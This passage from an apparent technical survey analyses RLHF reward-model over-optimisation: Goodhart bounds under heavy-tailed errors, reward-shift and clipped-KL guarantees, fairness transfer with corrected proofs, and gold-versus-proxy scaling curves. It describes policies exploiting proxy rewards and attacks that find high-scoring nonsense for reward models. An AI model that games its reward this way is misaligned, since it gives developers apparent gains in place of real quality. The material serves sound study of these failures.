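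A more hopeful theorem applies when the proxy is the sum of quality and an independent error, both light-tailed. If quality has no upper limit, average quality under the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

The printed proof of this theorem is circular because it assumes that the average quality is infinite, which is what it sets out to show. A short argument repairs the proof by writing the weight exp((quality + error)/β) as the product of a factor for quality and a factor for error. If quality and error are independent, the optimal policy's distribution of quality is the same as it would be without the error, and lowering β shifts that distribution upwards without limit.

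The repaired proof requires tails thinner than any exponential, which is a stricter condition than the paper's definition of light-tailed. For example, suppose quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error exceeds t with probability e^−t. The objective becomes infinite once β falls to 1, when average quality has risen by only one standard deviation.

Kwa and colleagues doubt that error and quality are independent in real reward models. One of their examples shows that quality can stop improving as scores rise, even if the error averages zero at every level of quality. In the example, quality is standard normal, and the error is zero except for responses with quality between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a variance of 4. Almost all of the very highest scores then go to these mediocre responses when they have large errors. The paper gives the average quality of the highest-scoring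 responses as 0 in the limit, but the correct value is 1, because the better mediocre responses need a smaller error to reach a high score. The paper's conclusion still holds, since quality stops improving either way.

They also use this kind of dependence to explain why earlier experiments found over-optimisation, even though the reward models in their own tests looked light-tailed.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

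Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal. Starling's were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic reference policy, Starling's scores also looked approximately normal.

Sampling rarely finds the most extreme scores, so the search for them also used a method designed for attacking language models. The highest-scoring token sequence it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama would almost never write it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points.

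These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart is not a near-term problem for models like Starling, but they do not rule it out. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and even 16,000 samples provide little information about the once-in-a-billion scores that the theorem depends on. The tests also measured the whole score rather than the error alone. A light-tailed score makes a light-tailed error likely, but heavy tails in the error and in the rest of the score could in principle cancel.

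Later work shows how easily such measurements go wrong. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) estimated the tail index of toxicity scores for text from four language models. The index is positive for heavy, power-law tails and zero for exponentially thin ones. Adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise the index by 0.28 when measured with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was 0.009 with 30,000.

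The measurement scale mattered even more. When toxicity was measured as a probability between 0 and 1, the index was 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean a very heavy tail. After conversion to log-odds, and with a higher threshold for what counts as extreme, it was between −0.18 and 0. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a standard tail distribution or check whether the estimate was stable across thresholds. By the formula Zhou uses, 16,000 samples with the top 5% counted as extreme would give the index a margin of about ±0.07, which is small enough to detect a very heavy tail but could miss a slightly heavy one.

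Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They therefore created heavy tails by raising a small reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs, which preserves the ranking of responses. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B using GRPO with a KL penalty at β = 1, and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. With the transformed scores, the proxy reward generally kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then collapsed.

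The collapse fits the theory, but the transformation also changes the scale of the scores. Raising a score of 2 to the 8th power gives 256, so part of the effect may come from the KL penalty being weaker relative to the reward.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by feeding it token sequences directly, without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the policy's scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. Training can therefore find abnormally high scores, some of them for nonsense, but the experiment does not show that the reference policy's own scores are heavy-tailed, which the theorem requires.

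### Reward shift and a clipped KL penalty

The entropy bound requires knowing how thin the tails of the error are. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, assume only that the reward model has a finite mean squared error on the kind of responses it was trained on. Their theorem compares the objective that a developer measures on a sample with the true objective, which uses the gold reward and the exact KL penalty. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most

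(1 + 2βτ) × [√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2nm))] + C√L + β E_π[max(|ℓ| − τ, 0)].

The part in square brackets is the sampling error from using n prompts and m responses to each. ℓ is the log-ratio of the policy's probability of a response to the reference policy's, and τ is the threshold at which the developer clips it. Clipping keeps a few extreme log-ratios from dominating the estimate. With 1,000 prompts, four responses each, β = 0.1, τ = 5 and 95% confidence, the sampling error is at most 0.14. More responses per prompt reduce only the second square root, so adding prompts usually reduces the error more.

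The middle term, C√L, is the error from reward shift. L is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution, and C measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution. To derive the term, let w be the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability in the training distribution. The policy's average error is the average of w × error over the training distribution. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √E[w²] × √E[error²], which is C√L.

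For best-of-N, C is at most N/√(2N − 1) if the reward model was trained on responses from the reference policy to the same prompts. The table compares the reward-shift term with the entropy bound for an error with mean zero under the reference policy and a typical size of 0.1.

| N | Largest average error if the error is sub-Gaussian with scale 0.1 | Largest average error if only √L = 0.1 is known |
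|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 2.24 |

The last figure is useless because the error between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1. The mean squared error can be small even when a few errors are very large, so the bound has to allow for a policy that favours the outputs where they occur. For the KL-regularised optimum with normal scores, C equals e^K, or about 148 at 5 nats.

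C also grows when deployment prompts differ from those in the preference data. Tang and colleagues split C into one factor for prompts and another for responses, so even an untrained policy can have a large reward-shift error if its users ask unfamiliar questions. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) derive a similar product of reward error and distance for methods that select among sampled responses. They call a prompt heavy-tailed when many responses to it score close to the maximum. Kwa and colleagues use the term differently, so the *Best-of-Tails* results do not test their theorem.

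The last term, the error from clipping, equals β times the average amount by which the log-ratio exceeds the threshold τ. If β is 0.1, τ is 5 and 2% of responses have a log-ratio of 15, the term is 0.1 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.02. Once a response is past the threshold, the penalty stops increasing even if the policy makes the response more likely. Collecting more samples doesn't remove this error.

Raising τ reduces the clipping error but increases the sampling error. The total error is smallest when the developer clips a fraction of responses equal to twice the bracketed expression. This fraction is 14% in the example and would be 1.4% with 100,000 prompts.

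Developers often compare several saved versions of a policy and keep the one with the best measured result. Tang and colleagues give a second theorem that accounts for this selection. In the example, choosing among 20 versions raises the sampling error from 0.14 to 0.19 but doesn't change the form of the other two terms.

The reward-shift term is hard to use as a numerical guarantee, because L also counts any error in the overall level of a prompt's scores, and preference pairs don't determine that level. The term is more useful for deciding what to change. Developers can fit the reward model better, which may take more preference data, or reduce C by collecting new preferences on responses from the current policy.

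### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

The bounds so far describe where a policy could end up, but not how long training takes to get there. Dividing every score and β by 1,000 leaves the optimal policy unchanged but makes plain gradient training 1,000 times slower at the same learning rate. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the speed depends on the reward variance, which is how much scores vary across the policy's own responses to a prompt.

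If the likely responses all score about the same, the gradient is close to zero because training has almost nothing to reinforce. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the initial reward variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum tenfold. The proof also shows that the higher derivatives of the objective are small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training starts.

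Accuracy, the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, does not measure these differences, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly while giving nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to write. A second theorem shows that such a model can make training arbitrarily slow. It also shows that a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can train the policy quickly if it scores one good response much higher than the rest. The theorem assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

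To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with several reward models, using a strong existing reward model as the gold standard. Five learned reward models ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly and had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. The researchers made a sixth by compressing the gaps between the gold scores, so it ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of 0.11. All were on the same overall scale.

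The perfectly accurate reward model raised the gold reward more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned proxy did better than training on the gold reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26. After one epoch, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. It had a correlation of 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, where accuracy was measured on both the policy's own and other responses. Six reward models are too few for precise correlations, and one of them was built to have high accuracy and low variance. In longer runs with the learned proxies, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

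When Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models with four public reward models, the one that produced the largest gold gain varied with the policy. Training with the highest-variance reward model raised the proxy score the most, but that reward model was inaccurate and did not produce the largest gold gains. The theorem does not distinguish variance due to quality from variance due to bias, so a strong preference for length or formatting can speed up training on the proxy without making the responses better.

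## Bounds on how reward fairness carries over to the policy

A reward model can have a small average error and still misjudge most of what one group of users asks for. Fairness research therefore bounds the differences between groups instead of the average error. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues do this for reward models in *Fairness-Aware Reward Optimization*. Their method, Faro, trains a reward model under a fairness constraint, and they argue that the fairness carries over to the policy. The argument is essentially the same in an early draft and a 2026 version, and several of its steps need correction.

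### Three definitions of a fair reward

Each preference pair comes with a sensitive attribute S, which should not affect the outcome, and an unrestricted attribute U, which may affect it. When a chatbot gives academic advice, S could be the student's gender and U the student's age. S can also describe people mentioned in the prompt. Let Y = 1 if the annotator preferred the first response in the pair, and Ŷ = 1 if the reward model scores that response higher.

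| Definition | What the groups defined by S must share |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | the same rate of Ŷ = 1 |
| Equalised odds | the same rate of Ŷ = 1 among pairs with Y = 1, and among pairs with Y = 0 |
| Counterfactual fairness | the same rate of Ŷ = 1 among pairs with the same U |

The violation is the largest difference between any two groups, and developers choose how large a violation to tolerate.

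The name of the third definition is misleading. Counterfactual fairness usually means that the outcome for an individual would not change if that person's protected attribute were different. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also uses this definition. Comparing different people who share the same U does not show whether the outcome would change for any one of them. The early draft sometimes calls the third definition "conditional fairness", which fits better.

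All three definitions also depend on which response comes first. Choi and colleagues put the annotator's choice first, so Y is always 1, and Ŷ = 1 means that the reward model agrees with the annotator. Demographic parity then requires equal accuracy across groups, and the equalised odds condition for Y = 0 applies to no data. If the order were random, any reward model would score the first response higher about half the time in every group, so demographic parity would hold automatically.

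A reward model can be equally accurate for two groups and still be biased. For example, it could be 70% accurate for both while its errors favour refusals for one group and helpful answers for the other. Detecting this requires the first response in each pair to always be the same type, such as the refusal.

### Training under a fairness constraint

Faro adds a penalty to the usual Bradley-Terry loss for each violated constraint:

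loss + Σ λ_j × (violation_j − tolerance_j).

The weights λ_j start at zero. In each round, the algorithm trains the reward model to near the minimum of this sum, then raises each λ_j whose violation is above the tolerance and lowers each one whose violation is below it. Each weight stays between zero and a cap R. After T rounds, the algorithm either averages the reward model's parameters over the rounds or keeps the version that does best on validation data.

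The rate of Ŷ = 1 changes only when two scores swap order, so it has no useful gradient for training. Faro therefore constrains a smooth proxy, the average predicted probability that the first response is preferred.

To limit the number of constraints, Faro compares every group with one reference group instead of comparing all pairs. Three gender categories and three employment categories make nine combined groups, which need 16 one-sided constraints for demographic parity instead of 72. This loosens the guarantee for pairs that don't include the reference group. If each group may differ from the reference group by up to 0.05, two of them may differ from each other by up to 0.10.

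### The guarantee for the reward model

Choi and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained reward model exceeds its fairness tolerance by no more than about

ρ + R/√T + √(ln(1/δ)/n_min),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here ρ is how far each round of training stops short of the minimum, and n_min is the number of pairs from the smallest group.

The second term cannot be right, because it shrinks as the cap R shrinks. When R is close to zero, the penalties have almost no effect and Faro is essentially ordinary reward training, yet the formula implies nearly perfect fairness. The proof derives a lower bound on the total penalty, but the result requires an upper bound on the violations.

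A standard argument gives a usable replacement. Let C be the extra preference loss of the best reward model that meets every constraint, compared with the best unconstrained one. That fair model pays no penalty, so in each round the trained model's loss plus penalty is at most ρ above the fair model's loss. Its penalty is therefore at most C + ρ. The update rule for λ guarantees that R times the average excess violation of any constraint is at most the average penalty plus RG/√T, where G limits the combined size of the violations. Dividing by R gives

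average excess violation ≤ (C + ρ)/R + G/√T.

If enforcing fairness raises the loss by 0.02 and training is otherwise exact, a cap of 1 leaves an excess of up to 0.02 however many rounds there are, and a cap of 0.1 leaves up to 0.2. The cap must therefore be large compared with this increase in loss. This version covers a reward model picked at random from the T rounds but not the averaged parameters, because averaging the weights of several fair neural networks need not produce a fair one.

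The guarantee also applies only to the smooth proxy. The proxy's violation can be smaller than the true one, although Choi and colleagues state that it never is. Suppose the reward model gives every preferred response in one group a 60% chance of winning. In another group, it gives two-thirds of the preferred responses an 80% chance and the rest a 20% chance. Both averages are 60%, so the proxy's violation is zero, but the reward model ranks all pairs correctly in the first group and only 67% in the second.

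The sampling term is broadly correct and shows how much less precise estimates are for small groups. For a reward model fixed in advance, 200 pairs from a group give the group's rate to within about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, and 5,000 pairs give it to within about 2.

### How much unfairness the KL penalty allows

Let Δ(π) be the demographic parity gap of a policy π, for example the largest difference between groups in how often π refuses. Choi and colleagues first prove that a stronger KL penalty keeps the best policy at least as close to the reference policy as a weaker one does. Let β₁ > β₂ be two penalty strengths, and let K₁ and K₂ be the KL divergences of their best policies from the reference policy. Each policy does at least as well as the other under its own penalty. Adding these two inequalities gives (β₁ − β₂)(K₂ − K₁) ≥ 0, so K₁ cannot exceed K₂.

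They then claim a limit on how much fine-tuning can increase unfairness:

Δ(π) ≤ Δ(π_ref) + √(2 KL(π ‖ π_ref)).

This bound relies on Pinsker's inequality, which limits changes in frequency to √(K/2), as described in the previous section. The frequencies for two groups can move in opposite directions, so the gap between them can grow by at most twice that, or √(2K).

A difference between two rates cannot exceed 1, so the bound allows any gap once √(2K) reaches 1, at K = 0.5 nats. Best-of-4 sampling exceeds this, at 0.64 nats. If the reference policy has a gap of 0.2, the bound stops being informative at 0.32 nats.

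Below 0.5 nats the bound can be false, because it averages the KL divergence over all prompts while Δ compares rates within groups. Suppose 5% of prompts come from one group, and fine-tuning raises the rate of some outcome in that group from 50% to 91%. This requires a KL divergence of 0.4 nats on those prompts. If the policy doesn't change on the other prompts, the average divergence is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 nats. The bound then limits the gap to √0.04 = 0.2, but the actual gap is 0.41.

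The example is an optimum of the KL-regularised objective, so restricting the claim to optimal policies would not exclude it. It arises at β = 1 when a reward model adds 2.36 points to the outcome on the small group's prompts and nothing elsewhere.

The proof applies Pinsker's inequality to the wrong event. When the divergence is averaged over all prompts, the inequality bounds the joint probability that a prompt comes from a given group and its response has the outcome. The proof omits the next step, which is to divide by the group's share of prompts, here 5%, to get the rate within the group.

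Measuring the divergence separately for each group corrects the bound. Let K_i be the average KL divergence on group i's prompts, p_i the policy's rate of the outcome in that group, and q_i the reference policy's rate. Pinsker's inequality gives |p_i − q_i| ≤ √(K_i/2). For any two groups i and j,

p_i − p_j = (p_i − q_i) + (q_i − q_j) + (q_j − p_j),

and therefore

Δ(π) ≤ Δ(π_ref) + max over i ≠ j of [√(K_i/2) + √(K_j/2)].

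In the example, this allows a gap of 0.45, just above the actual gap of 0.41. The published formula also becomes valid if its KL divergence is the largest of the groups' average KL divergences.

A developer who knows only the overall divergence K can still use the groups' shares of prompts, w_i and w_j. Because w_iK_i + w_jK_j is at most K, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the increase in the gap between the two groups to

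√((K/2) × (1/w_i + 1/w_j)).

For two groups of equal size this equals √(2K), so the published bound is correct in that case. It gets worse as one group shrinks:

| Smaller group's share, with two groups | Limit on the increase in the gap at an overall KL of 0.02 nats | Overall KL at which the limit reaches 1, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 5% | 0.46 | 0.095 |
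| 1% | 1 | 0.02 |

Training already computes the log-ratios needed for the KL divergence, so reporting it by group requires only knowing each prompt's group. For rare outcomes, solving the exact two-outcome KL formula gives a much tighter limit than Pinsker's inequality. If the reference policy insults 1% of a group's users and K_i is 0.1 nats, the upper bound on the fine-tuned policy's rate is 23% with Pinsker's inequality but 8% with the exact formula.

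The group-wise form has a precedent in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022), which bounds how unfair a fixed classifier can become when the population changes and gives each group its own limit on the change. Fine-tuning changes the policy rather than the prompts, but the reason for separate limits is the same: a small group can change a great deal without moving the average much.

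### A fairer reward can give a less fair policy

The drift bound limits how much worse fairness can get. Choi and colleagues also claim that a fair reward improves it. They compare the best policy for a Faro reward model with the best policy for an unconstrained one, using the same preference data, reference policy and β. According to their theorem,

Δ(π_fair) ≤ Δ(π_plain) + ε,

where ε is the slack in the reward model's fairness guarantee. The draft states this "under standard monotonicity assumptions", but the 2026 version drops those words.

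On any one prompt, a larger difference in score produces a larger change in the odds. But the policy's rates also depend on the reference policy's rates, so it does not follow that a reward model with smaller differences between groups must give a policy with smaller differences between groups, which is the proof's conclusion.

Suppose there are two possible responses, a and b, and annotators prefer a in both groups. The reference policy gives a to 50% of one group and 10% of the other, and β is 1.

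| | Reference policy | Reward gaps of 1 and 1 | Reward gaps of 1 and 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, rate of a | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| Group 2, rate of a | 10% | 23% | 73% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 40 | 50 | 0 |

The equal reward produces the unequal policy, which is less equal than the reference policy. Both reward models are perfectly fair by the formal definition, because both always rank a first. Under the smooth proxy, the equal reward has a violation of 0 and the unequal reward has one of 0.23. The proof's claim of monotonicity is false under either measure.

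The case so far refutes a step of the proof, and adding annotators to it gives a counterexample to the theorem itself, if demographic parity means an equal predicted preference for a. Suppose each group supplies half of the preference pairs, and annotators choose a 73% of the time in the first group and 96% in the second. Unconstrained training then learns the reward gaps of 1 and 3.2, and its policy treats the groups equally. Training with exact parity learns a reward gap of 1.7 for both groups, and its policy produces a 85% of the time for the first group and 38% for the second. The constraint therefore creates a difference of 47 percentage points, even though ε is zero.

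Log-odds show why this happens. If g_i is the reward gap in group i, the optimal policy's log-odds of a are the reference policy's log-odds plus g_i/β. The difference in log-odds between the two groups is therefore

(difference in the reference policy) + (g₁ − g₂)/β.

If the reward gap is the same in both groups, fine-tuning leaves the reference policy's log-odds difference between them unchanged. In the example, that difference is ln 9, or about 2.2, so removing it at β = 1 requires the reward to favour a by 2.2 points more in the second group. At β = 0.1, 0.22 points is enough.

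A weaker penalty can also close the gap between groups when their rewards are equal, by bringing both groups near 100%. With a reward gap of 1 in both groups, the 40-point gap between them in the reference policy grows to 50 points at β = 1, then falls to 43 at β = 0.5 and 5 at β = 0.2. The KL divergence, by contrast, rises steadily as β falls.

Choi and colleagues also describe a DPO version with the same limitation. It applies the constraint to β times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy. This quantity measures how much training changes the preference for a response in each group, so meeting the constraint leaves the reference policy's inequality in place.

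### When fairness does carry over

The transfer argument works under stronger conditions. Suppose each prompt from one group has a counterpart from the other that differs only in the demographic detail, and the reference policy gives the outcome at the same rate on both. Then if the reward gaps on the two prompts are equal, the fine-tuned policy also gives the outcome at the same rate on both, for any β.

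If the reward gaps differ slightly, the difference in rates has a simple limit. The curve that converts log-odds to probability has a slope of at most 1/4, so on each matched pair of prompts

|p₁ − p₂| ≤ |g₁ − g₂| / (4β).

If the reward gaps differ by 0.2 points, the rates can differ by at most 5 percentage points at β = 1 and 50 at β = 0.1. When scores vary among responses with the same outcome, β ln(m₁/m₀) replaces the reward gap, where m₁ and m₀ are the average exponential weights of responses with and without the outcome.

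Even if two groups have the same average outcome rate under the reference policy and the same reward gap, their rates can differ after fine-tuning. Suppose the reference policy gives the outcome 50% of the time on every prompt from one group. In the other group, it gives the outcome 10% of the time on half of the prompts and 90% on the rest, which also averages 50%. With a reward gap of 1 on every prompt and β = 1, fine-tuning raises the average rate to 73% in the first group and 60% in the second.

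Even with matched prompts, the reward model with the smaller difference between groups does not always give the fairer policy. With even reference rates and β = 1, reward gaps of 0 and 0.5 produce rates 12 percentage points apart. Gaps of 5 and 6 differ by twice as much, but both produce rates above 99%, only 0.4 points apart. The theorem's inequality holds with no slack if the unconstrained reward always favours the same group and, on every matched pair, the fair reward's two gaps lie between the unconstrained reward's two gaps.

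Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 such matched pairs of prompts, which differ only in race or gender. They labelled each pair by whether the difference matters to the task, because the right answer to a medical question, for example, may depend on the patient's race or gender. The open Skywork reward model they used scored the same response higher when the prompt described a white or male person.

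Some of that difference may come from the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. Demir and colleagues remove this constant by swapping words such as "he" and "she", then scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. They also report that standard reinforcement learning improved responses overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups. GRPO does not prevent this, because it compares each response only with others to the same prompt.

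### What the Faro experiments test

The constraint works in an ordinary prediction task. The early draft tests Faro on US census data, where the outcome, whether a person has a job, has a fixed meaning. Training for demographic parity reduced the violation from 0.037 for an unconstrained model to 0.007, while a standard method that corrects predictions after training reduced it only to 0.026. Accuracy rose slightly, from 87.7% to 88.9%, but the difference is within the reported variation. The results for equalised odds and counterfactual fairness point in the same direction but vary too much to be convincing.

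In their language-model experiments, Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a dataset of ratings by people from many countries, and tested them on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people from different social groups. In BBQ's ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct choice is to say that nobody can tell. A bias score of zero means that wrong answers don't lean towards stereotypes.

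The 2026 version adds a test on HolisticBias, a set of prompts that mention many demographic groups. The language model generated ten responses to each prompt, the reward model selected one, and a separate classifier scored the selected response for toxicity. The ratio in the table is the toxicity of the selected responses divided by that of responses taken directly from the language model, so a value below 1 means that selection reduced toxicity.

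| Model and measure | Baseline | Faro, demographic parity | Faro, equalised odds | Faro, counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b, BBQ ambiguous bias | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini, BBQ ambiguous bias | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, BBQ ambiguous bias | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |
| Gemma-2-2b, toxicity ratio | 0.712 | 0.462 | 0.193 | 0.356 |
| Phi-3-Mini, toxicity ratio | 1.007 | 0.947 | 0.925 | 0.995 |
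| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, toxicity ratio | 0.945 | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.935 |

Bias on the ambiguous questions fell in all nine comparisons, with little loss of accuracy. When Gemma was trained for demographic parity, its accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.2%. On questions where the text does contain the answer, Gemma's bias score moved slightly further from zero, from −0.81 to −1.01. Only Gemma showed large reductions in toxicity, and the ratios for the other two models changed by at most 0.08.

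These experiments do not test the transfer theorem. On BBQ, the reward model scores the answer options and the highest score wins, so no policy is involved. Choosing one of ten responses is best-of-10 sampling, which involves no reinforcement learning and has a KL divergence of at most 1.4 nats from the language model. A plot for Gemma does vary β. The 2026 version describes the trade-off between accuracy and fairness as particularly robust for β between 0.03 and 0.1, while the early draft noted some sensitivity around 0.05. Neither version describes a reinforcement-learning run at each value.

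The BBQ baseline is also the original language model, not a reward model trained on PRISM without the constraint, so some of the improvement could come from the PRISM training rather than the constraint. The theorem compares a constrained reward model with an unconstrained one, so a direct test would be to fine-tune one policy on each, with the same β, and compare the outcome rates for each group.

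Choi and colleagues also prove that some settings of β and the tolerances are Pareto optimal, meaning no other setting improves accuracy without reducing fairness, or the reverse. Such settings exist under very weak conditions, even when all of them are unfair, so the result does not help a developer judge whether an acceptable compromise exists.

### Equal rates and unequal losses

Equal rates can hide an unequal loss when groups want different things. *MaxMin-RLHF* measures how much a group loses, by its own preferences, when the policy learns from one reward fitted to everyone. Its main theorem gives a lower limit on this loss, proportional to

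ε × (1 − η) / β²,

where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. The factor 1 − η has a modest effect, since it is 0.5 for a group that makes up half of the population and 0.95 for one that makes up 5%.

As printed, the theorem cannot hold for groups whose preferences differ only slightly. The identity behind the optimal-policy formula shows that the loss equals β times the KL divergence from the pooled policy to the group's optimal policy. For small differences in preference, the loss shrinks with the square of the difference, but the printed lower bound shrinks only linearly, so the loss eventually falls below it. Squaring ε(1 − η) would give the right scaling.

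The identity also gives each group's exact loss compared with its own best policy. In the earlier example of a coffee-drinking majority and a tea-drinking minority, with an even reference policy and β = 1, the pooled policy suggests coffee to everyone 59% of the time. The demographic parity gap is zero, but the coffee drinkers lose 0.58 points and the tea drinkers lose 1.11.

Fitting a separate reward to each group can reduce this loss but needs enough data from each. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that the method in *MaxMin-RLHF* does much worse when groups have unequal amounts of data, and proves guarantees for an alternative that learns what the groups' preferences have in common.

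Accurate rewards for every group may still produce unequal results, because training can stop well short of the optimum. In the example with reference rates of 50% and 10%, the same reward gap initially changes the log-odds 2.8 times as fast in the first group, if the policy has a separate parameter for each prompt. The second group changes more slowly because it has fewer examples of the better response to reinforce.

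Kim and Choi (2026) argue in *To Go Far, Go Together* that users whose reward models are hard to optimise could become a new underserved group. They tested this in simulated robot control, with 12 artificial users who preferred different speeds and styles of movement. Optimising each user's reward model separately gave average satisfaction of 0.18 to 0.34 across four tasks with noise-free feedback. Starting from policies already trained for other users raised this to between 0.32 and 0.51, and much of the gain went to the users who had been worst served. Language models may behave differently, but the result shows that fairness guarantees for the optimal policy need not hold for a policy partway through training.

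### Testing the finished policy

A developer can avoid most of these assumptions by testing the policy after training. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, hold back some prompts for this purpose. They first train the policy under a deliberately strict limit on harmfulness. They then calculate an upper confidence limit on its average harmfulness on the held-back prompts:

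sample mean + t × (standard deviation / √m),

where m is the number of prompts and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If this limit is above the threshold, the algorithm returns no policy, and the developer can fall back on the original model. They applied the method to harmfulness in three small language models, but the underlying framework also covers fairness.

A fairness test would compare the two groups' outcome rates directly. If both rates are near 50% and the sample shows a difference of 4 percentage points, about 380 held-out prompts from each group are enough to establish with 95% confidence that the true difference is below 10 points. The calculation requires no assumptions about the reward model, β or the KL divergence. However, the result applies only to the outcome the developer chose to measure and to prompts like those in the test.

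The test's reliability also depends on how the outcome is measured. Chittepu and colleagues score harmfulness with a learned model fitted by the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. This loss does not fix a zero point for the scores, so their average has no fixed reference point for comparison with a threshold. Any bias in the scoring model also passes into the test. Using outcomes that people or a simple program can check, such as whether the policy refused, reduces both problems.

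## Experiments on over-optimising a reward model

The bounds limit how far gold reward can fall behind proxy reward, but they do not predict when gold reward will start to fall. Finding that point requires measuring true quality many times during training. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) made an early attempt using human judges. As PPO optimised a summarisation model against a reward model, people at first preferred its summaries more often, then less often. Under the heaviest optimisation, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Tracking this change in detail is expensive because each measurement requires a new set of human ratings.

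### A large reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model, OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of the policy's responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back 10% of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model, which is far cheaper than paying people to judge them.

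This design isolates one kind of error, the proxy's failure to learn the gold model's preferences. It leaves out any bias that human annotators put into the labels. If the gold model gives longer answers higher scores, the experiment counts them as better.

One of the paper's examples uses a proxy with 12 million parameters to choose among sampled answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold model. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, with scores of 0.95 and 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole above the correct answer, a sponge, so gold reward is itself only an approximation of quality.

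### The over-optimisation curve

Averaged over many prompts, gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the curves with the distance d = √KL, where KL is the policy's divergence from its starting point:

- best-of-N: gold gain = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near the start of training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

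To find the peak of the reinforcement-learning curve, set its derivative to zero:

a − b·ln d − b = 0, so ln d = a/b − 1.

With the illustrative (not fitted) values a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at d = e, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 nats. It returns to zero when ln d = a/b = 2, where the KL divergence is about 55 nats.

| KL, in nats | d | Gold gain with a = 1 and b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
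| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 1.12 |
| 55 | 7.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 10.00 | −1.51 |

The peak in gold reward is broad enough that any KL between 4 and 13 nats gives at least 95% of the maximum gain, so a developer who stops somewhat early or late loses little. The decline after the peak is not visible in the proxy reward, which grew roughly in proportion to d in the experiments. By the time the gold gain had disappeared, the proxy gain would be about 2.7 times its value at the gold peak.

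Whatever the values of the constants, the gain under the reinforcement-learning formula returns to zero at e² (about 7.4) times the KL at its peak. The gain under the best-of-N formula returns to zero at four times the KL at its own peak.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller *b*, while under reinforcement learning the same value of *a* worked for all sizes. Small changes in *b* have a large effect. In the example, lowering *b* from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the maximum gain from 1.36 to 1.79.

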